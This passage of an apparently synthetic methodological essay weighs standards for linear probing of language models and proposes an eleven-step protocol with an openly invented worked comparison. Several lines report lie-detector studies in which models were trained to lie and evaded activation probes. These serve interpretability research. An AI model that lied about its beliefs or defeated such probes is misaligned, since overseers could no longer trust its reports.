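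Whether a representation counts as uniform depends on how strictly the protocol defines a single method. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts, but in much later layers for arithmetic and for counting items in a list. Reading every statement at the same layer could therefore make the representation look less uniform than it is. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a method that reads different layers for different kinds of sentence, as long as it works across a wide range of subjects.

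Accuracy is hard to apply across model sizes because small models recall fewer facts. Scores on a fixed set of statements would mix differences in recall with differences in how models represent the facts they can recall. One remedy is to report separate scores for facts that every model in the comparison can recall.

So far, probes do not meet these standards well enough to support firm claims about belief. *Did you lie?* tested lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters that had instructions or motives to lie. The detectors did better on more capable models, but both activation probes did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning indicated they believed. A detector that read this reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study had used the same kind of evidence to verify the beliefs.

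### Decodability by a stated reader

On a deflationary alternative, "represents" means only that a specified decoder can recover the property. Harding uses a similar idea for single activations, defining the information an activation carries relative to a particular probe. If the probe assigns probability 0.9 to "verb" and 0.1 to "noun", about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, compared with 1 bit if it assigns 0.5 to each. This measure does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. Harding treats carrying information as only one part of representation, whereas a deflationist would treat decodability as sufficient.

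This resolves some disagreements. A linear reader can decode "mine" and "yours" from Othello-GPT but apparently not "black" and "white", and both statements can be true of the same activations. It also avoids overclaiming when a linear probe fails. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that networks may contain several formats of representation, so a linear probe could miss a property stored in another format.

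A drawback of the deflationary view is that a representation no longer explains behaviour. If a probe can decode "verb" from the activation for "waltzes", that does not explain why BERT rejected the sentence. Averaged static word vectors would also count as representing longitude. Deflationists can accept this, but then they can't cite a high probe score as evidence that a model has a map of the world.

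This view requires the least of a protocol. Researchers would have to publish all their choices, a held-out score and its uncertainty, but they would not need interventions. To compare models, they would still have to use the same reader for each, and it is debatable whether linear probes of different widths count as the same.

### Construct validity

Researchers can also treat the question as one of measurement. Psychologists can't observe anxiety directly, so they ask whether scores on an anxiety questionnaire behave as scores for anxiety should. This is a test of the questionnaire's construct validity. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) warn of a "crisis of measurement" in *Undesirable biases in NLP*, a paper on bias in language models.

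On this view, information, use and the possibility of error are not a checklist that settles whether a representation exists. Each supplies evidence about what a score means, alongside other evidence. For a truth probe, a protocol might require the following:

- Scores agree with those from another method, such as a probe trained on different texts.
- Scores change little when only a correlated property changes, as in Klein's edited reviews.
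- Scores are stable across prompts that ask for the same thing, which Noël's framings were not.
- Scores predict behaviour that should depend on truth, and interventions change it.

Validity also depends on how researchers use a score. A probe might be good enough to flag false statements in one model but unsuitable for comparing two. Klein's probes for service sentiment, for example, relied more on food comments in Qwen than in Gemma. A protocol for comparisons would have to repeat the validity checks in every model, or at least in several models of each family and across the range of sizes.

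The main difficulty is that researchers need a theory of the property before they can say how a probe's scores for it should behave. Grammar gives fairly exact predictions, such as which verb form follows a plural subject, but belief gives vaguer ones because a model's behaviour also depends on its aims. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform, although the two would behave very differently. If a belief probe fails to predict behaviour, either the probe or the assumption about the model's aims could be wrong.

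## What a standard protocol could fix and what it cannot

A general protocol can settle many smaller choices, and several groups have published rules for doing so, but no general protocol can supply the theory that each property needs.

### The published recommendations

Ferreira and colleagues issued five guidelines with their program Probe-Ably in 2021. They advised researchers to compare representations of the same size where possible, and to trust a difference more if it holds for both simple and complex probes. Researchers should also look at trends rather than single scores, and distrust accuracy where selectivity is low. Finally, they should choose a type of probe that matches how they expect the model to store the property, because a linear probe, for example, assumes a linear relationship.

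Barez and colleagues list six standards:

- report a control task
- use the simplest adequate probe
- test by intervention whether the model uses the property
- show the trend across layers as well as the peak
- keep claims about encoding apart from claims about use
- check that results are stable across random seeds and data splits

Recent reanalyses have added further rules. Noël asks researchers to report the score under every prompt framing, the score of a direction with no content, and all the implementation choices. Garg asks for a floor, a ceiling and the share of the headroom between them. Barenholtz asks researchers to compare every decoding result with static word vectors and to describe both the kind and the size of the model's advantage.

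| Question | Ferreira and colleagues | Barez and colleagues | Reanalyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | control task | control task | simple inputs (Garg), static vectors (Barenholtz), contentless direction (Noël) |
| Complexity of probe | a wide range | as simple as possible | – |
| Layers | – | all, not only the best | state which ones count (Noël) |
| Prompts | – | – | many, all reported (Noël) |
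| Stability | – | seeds and data splits | spread of the baseline (Noël) |
| Use by the model | – | intervention | – |
| Different widths | match if possible | – | – |

All of them agree that a raw score needs a baseline, but they disagree on which one. Only Ferreira and colleagues address model width, and they advise testing a wide range of probe complexities when models differ in width. Barez and colleagues list comparing layers as an appropriate use of probing, but do not mention comparing models. They also propose a broader framework for evaluating interpretability methods, but concede that its thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding.

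The choice of baseline can decide the result. Garg recomputed baselines for several published studies from the input text alone. For Gurnee and Tegmark's places around the world, counts of short letter sequences in the names gave an R² of 0.61, slightly more than Barenholtz got from averaged word vectors. The published probes still scored well above that baseline. For places in New York City, the baseline was 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.36 on the 70-billion one. Neither model clearly beats the baseline, although the larger one scores much higher than the smaller. Where no single baseline is right, Garg recommends reporting a series of them, from the poorest input to the richest.

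Correcting for format after the data has been collected can mislead. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for three types of reasoning, using 250 questions of each type, and accuracy was 100%. They then removed everything a linear model could predict from a question's source, its number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance, and they concluded that format explained the whole result. But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing what source could predict also removed every linear trace of reasoning type. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented reasoning types perfectly. Their advice to check for format is sound, but the check needs a dataset in which reasoning type varies independently of source.

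### A protocol step by step

The steps below combine these recommendations with the evidence from earlier experiments. "Convention" marks a choice that could reasonably have been made differently but must be the same for everyone.

1. Write down the property, the purpose of the comparison and the baselines before looking at any scores. This includes deciding which prompts count as equivalent, which Kishore calls a substantive decision and not a technical one. (Widely recommended.)
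2. Collect texts from at least two sources, balance known correlates between the classes, and keep one source for testing. All versions of a fact belong on the same side of the split. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) did this in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, where each medical question appeared in four writing styles with a right and a wrong answer. (Widely recommended.)
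3. Write at least nine framings of the prompt and report the score for each. (Supported by one study, and the number depends on the models.)
4. Fix the token position and the pooling. For whole texts, one option is the average over the text's own tokens, without start markers, end markers or padding, as Odonnat and colleagues used. The probe should be trained on the same kind of vector that it will score. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted a direction at the last token and then took its highest score over all tokens, the result was worse in every case. (Convention.)
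5. Show the score at every layer, and take the headline score from a depth fixed in advance or chosen on development data. (Widely recommended.) Count layers from zero and divide by the number of layers minus one, as both Odonnat and colleagues and *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) do. In a 32-layer model, 60% depth is then layer 18, after rounding down. (Convention. The 60% rule itself is supported by one study.)
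6. Report scores at full width and at one common width. (Matching widths is supported by the Probe-Ably guidelines, but the number is a convention.)
7. Use logistic regression with a penalty scaled to each model's activations, and repeat with a more flexible probe. Train on well over twice as many examples as the widest model's width, or show a learning curve. (Simple probes are widely recommended. One study supports the scaled penalty.)
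8. Report floors from simple text features and from an untrained copy of each model, along with a control task that offers a usable shortcut. (Baselines are widely recommended, but this set is a convention.)
9. Repeat over seeds and splits, and give an interval. Mishra and colleagues resampled whole facts, because treating the right and wrong versions of a fact as independent makes the interval too narrow. (Widely recommended.)
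10. If the conclusion is that the model uses the property, intervene, and compare the effect with that of random directions. When Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B, the targeted directions did not do significantly better than 20 random ones (p = 0.286). (Widely recommended.)
11. Publish the prompts as files, the labels, the splits, the code, the exact version of each model and the scores at every layer, with the axes of each array labelled. (Supported by one study. Noël could reanalyse two groups' results only because they had released such files.)

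For step 6, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a simple method, which it uses as a control. It multiplies each activation z by a random matrix R with 64 columns:

z̃ = Rᵀz, where each entry of R is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/64

The result has 64 numbers whatever the model's width, and its squared length is on average the same as that of z. Neither the labels nor the texts affect R, so R can't overfit to them. But each of the 64 numbers mixes together everything in the activation, so a weakly encoded property that a full-width probe could isolate may be lost. The full-width score is therefore needed as well.

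The protocol standardises how to build a probe, but each new version of a model needs a new probe because further training can move a direction. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version further trained with reinforcement learning. Probes separated reasoning questions from factual ones with an AUROC of 1.00 in both versions, but the difference-of-means directions had an average cosine of only 0.45 between the two versions.

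### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher asks whether truth is more decodable from a large model than from a small one. The small model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, and the large one has 64 layers and a width of 5,120. All the numbers are invented. The changes in the first four rows are cumulative, and the last two rows each subtract a floor from the fourth.

| AUROC | Small | Large | Large minus small |
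|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, layer with the best test score, full width | 0.80 | 0.91 | +0.11 |
| Layer chosen on development data | 0.79 | 0.88 | +0.09 |
| Activations reduced to 64 numbers | 0.78 | 0.84 | +0.06 |
| Average over nine prompts | 0.78 | 0.81 | +0.03 |
| Average minus word-count floor (0.70 for both) | 0.08 | 0.11 | +0.03 |
| Average minus untrained copy (0.62 and 0.68) | 0.16 | 0.13 | −0.03 |

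The first correction removes the advantage of picking the best of 64 layers instead of the best of 16. The second makes the probes equally wide, but it doesn't prove that the lost 0.03 was an artefact, because the reduction may also discard information that the large model really has.

Across the nine prompts, the large model's lead is +0.06, +0.03, +0.05, −0.02, +0.05, +0.01, +0.07, −0.01 and +0.03. The average is 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.031. The standard error is 0.031/√9, or about 0.010, which gives a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.054. The large model is ahead on average, but a researcher who used only the fourth or eighth prompt would have reported the opposite. The interval accounts only for the choice of prompt, so resampling the facts as well would widen it.

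The word-count floor is the same for both models and can't change their order. The untrained copies can, because a probe does better on the large untrained network than on the small one. After subtraction, the small model leads by 0.03. Garg's share of headroom, with a ceiling of 1, gives a third answer:

small: (0.78 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.42

large: (0.81 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.41

The original conclusion holds if it means that a linear probe can decode truth somewhat better from the large model, but not if it means that training taught the large model more about truth. A protocol has to specify in advance which claim a study is testing, and therefore which row to use. Even then, the result applies only to these two models, and a claim about size in general would need several models of each size.

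### Practical limits

Outsiders can't run the protocol on closed models, because they can't read the activations. Sometimes they can't see the texts either, as with the stories used to find the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers could run a public script on their own models and publish the scores and the texts. Others could then check the text baselines, but they would have to trust the developers about the activations.

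Even with open models, "the same position" may not exist. Tokenisers split words differently, so the last token of a name might be a fragment in one model and the whole name in another. In Barenholtz's data, 97% of the names took more than one token in Pythia, with a median of three. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) reads a special summary token in BERT-style encoders and the last token in decoders. Prompts don't always carry over either. One Gemma 2 model accepts no system message, so Noël had to move the instruction into the user's message, which confounded model family with prompt layout. Some models have an extra multiplication inside the MLP, and Odonnat and colleagues had to decide which steps in those MLPs corresponded to the steps of a standard one.

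When models reason at length before answering, there are thousands of token positions to probe. If one model writes 300 tokens before answering and another writes 3,000, a probe could read the last token, the halfway point or the average, but none of these is clearly the same stage of reasoning in both. A probe can also predict the label from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* checks for this with a control that gives all states at one position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. Sahoo and colleagues switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode, which makes the position well defined, but their results then describe a mode that users may not choose for hard questions.

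Any fixed rule for choosing a layer will suit some architectures or probes better than others. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. Its general selection rule picked layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes, which were weak or close to chance there on most tests. The study then used a different rule for those two, which picked layers 22 and 36, and reported the early layers as controls. This exception was reasonable and openly reported, but if every model may have its own exceptions, the scores will partly measure how much effort went into tuning each one. A compromise is to give each model the same number of attempts, for example ten evenly spaced depths and three regularisation penalties, and choose among them on development data.

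Public test sets may also be in the training data. Chaudhary and colleagues cited this risk when they excluded the Qwen models, whose smaller versions had scored unusually high. Noël points out that sensitivity to prompts would produce the same pattern. Contamination should raise a model's scores under any framing, but in Noël's data the small Qwen models beat the large ones under exactly half of the 36 framings. This doesn't rule out contamination, but it shows that high scores under one framing can't establish it. Secret test sets would prevent leaks, but nobody else could rerun the study. Researchers could instead publish a recipe for generating the test texts and make new ones for each round. They would then have to check that the choice of generator doesn't affect the results, as Mishra and colleagues did when they had a second language model rewrite their questions.

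Finally, agreement on a procedure makes scores repeatable without making them valid. Kishore notes that if every version of a measurement rewards the same irrelevant feature, such as length, the generalizability coefficient goes up. Suppose real differences between models have a variance of 1 and the error variance is also 1. The coefficient is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If a consistent response to text length adds an independent variance of 3 between models, the coefficient becomes 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The measurement then meets the usual standard for reliability, although three quarters of the variance it reliably measures comes from text length.

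The same risk exists with real data. In Nabi's experiment, a classifier that used only the words of the questions reached an AUROC of 0.99, so the probe's perfect score is little evidence of reasoning, even if others reproduce it. The scores of Mishra and colleagues' probes for correct medical answers fell by about 0.10 on new writing styles and 0.03 on new specialties, but by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions. Anyone who repeated the protocol on the original collection would have got the same good scores and missed the larger losses.

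### One fixed standard or a range of protocols

The best argument for a single standard is that it stops researchers from picking a favourable design. It also makes papers comparable. When studies use different prompts, Kishore recommends the dependability coefficient, which also counts as error any change that raises or lowers every model's score together. This coefficient is never higher than the generalizability coefficient. In Noël's main analysis, dependability was 0.014 and generalizability was 0.018. Fixing the code helps a great deal. In another of Noël's analyses, the coefficient was 0.041 when the implementation could vary and 0.526 when it was fixed.

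However, much of that gain comes from narrowing the claim. If everyone uses the same prompt, the variation between models that is specific to that prompt no longer counts as error. In Noël's main analysis, where that variation is about 46 times the variance between models, the coefficient for one fixed framing rises from 0.018 to

(1 + 46) / (1 + 46 + 3.4/4 + 32/4) = 0.84

A standard prompt would therefore give stable rankings that mostly reflect how each model responds to that prompt. The choice of version also matters, because the coefficient ranged from 0.048 to 0.477 across nine implementations that Noël scored separately.

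Reporting results from a range of protocols shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice of protocol. This takes more computation, since nine prompts need nine times as many runs, although Noël's main results for ten small models took about six hours on one consumer graphics processor. Researchers could also make the range misleading by including weak protocols until every difference disappears, or by leaving out protocols whose results contradict their conclusion.

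A fixed core with a short list of variations, both declared in advance, seems better than either extreme. The core would give one score per model that others can reproduce, and the variations would change the prompts, the common width, the type of probe and the source of the texts. A claim that one model encodes a property better should then depend on how consistently the models keep the same order across the variations. In the worked comparison, the researcher would report the large model's lead of 0.03 alongside the fact that the small model came out ahead on two of the nine prompts and when the untrained copies were subtracted.
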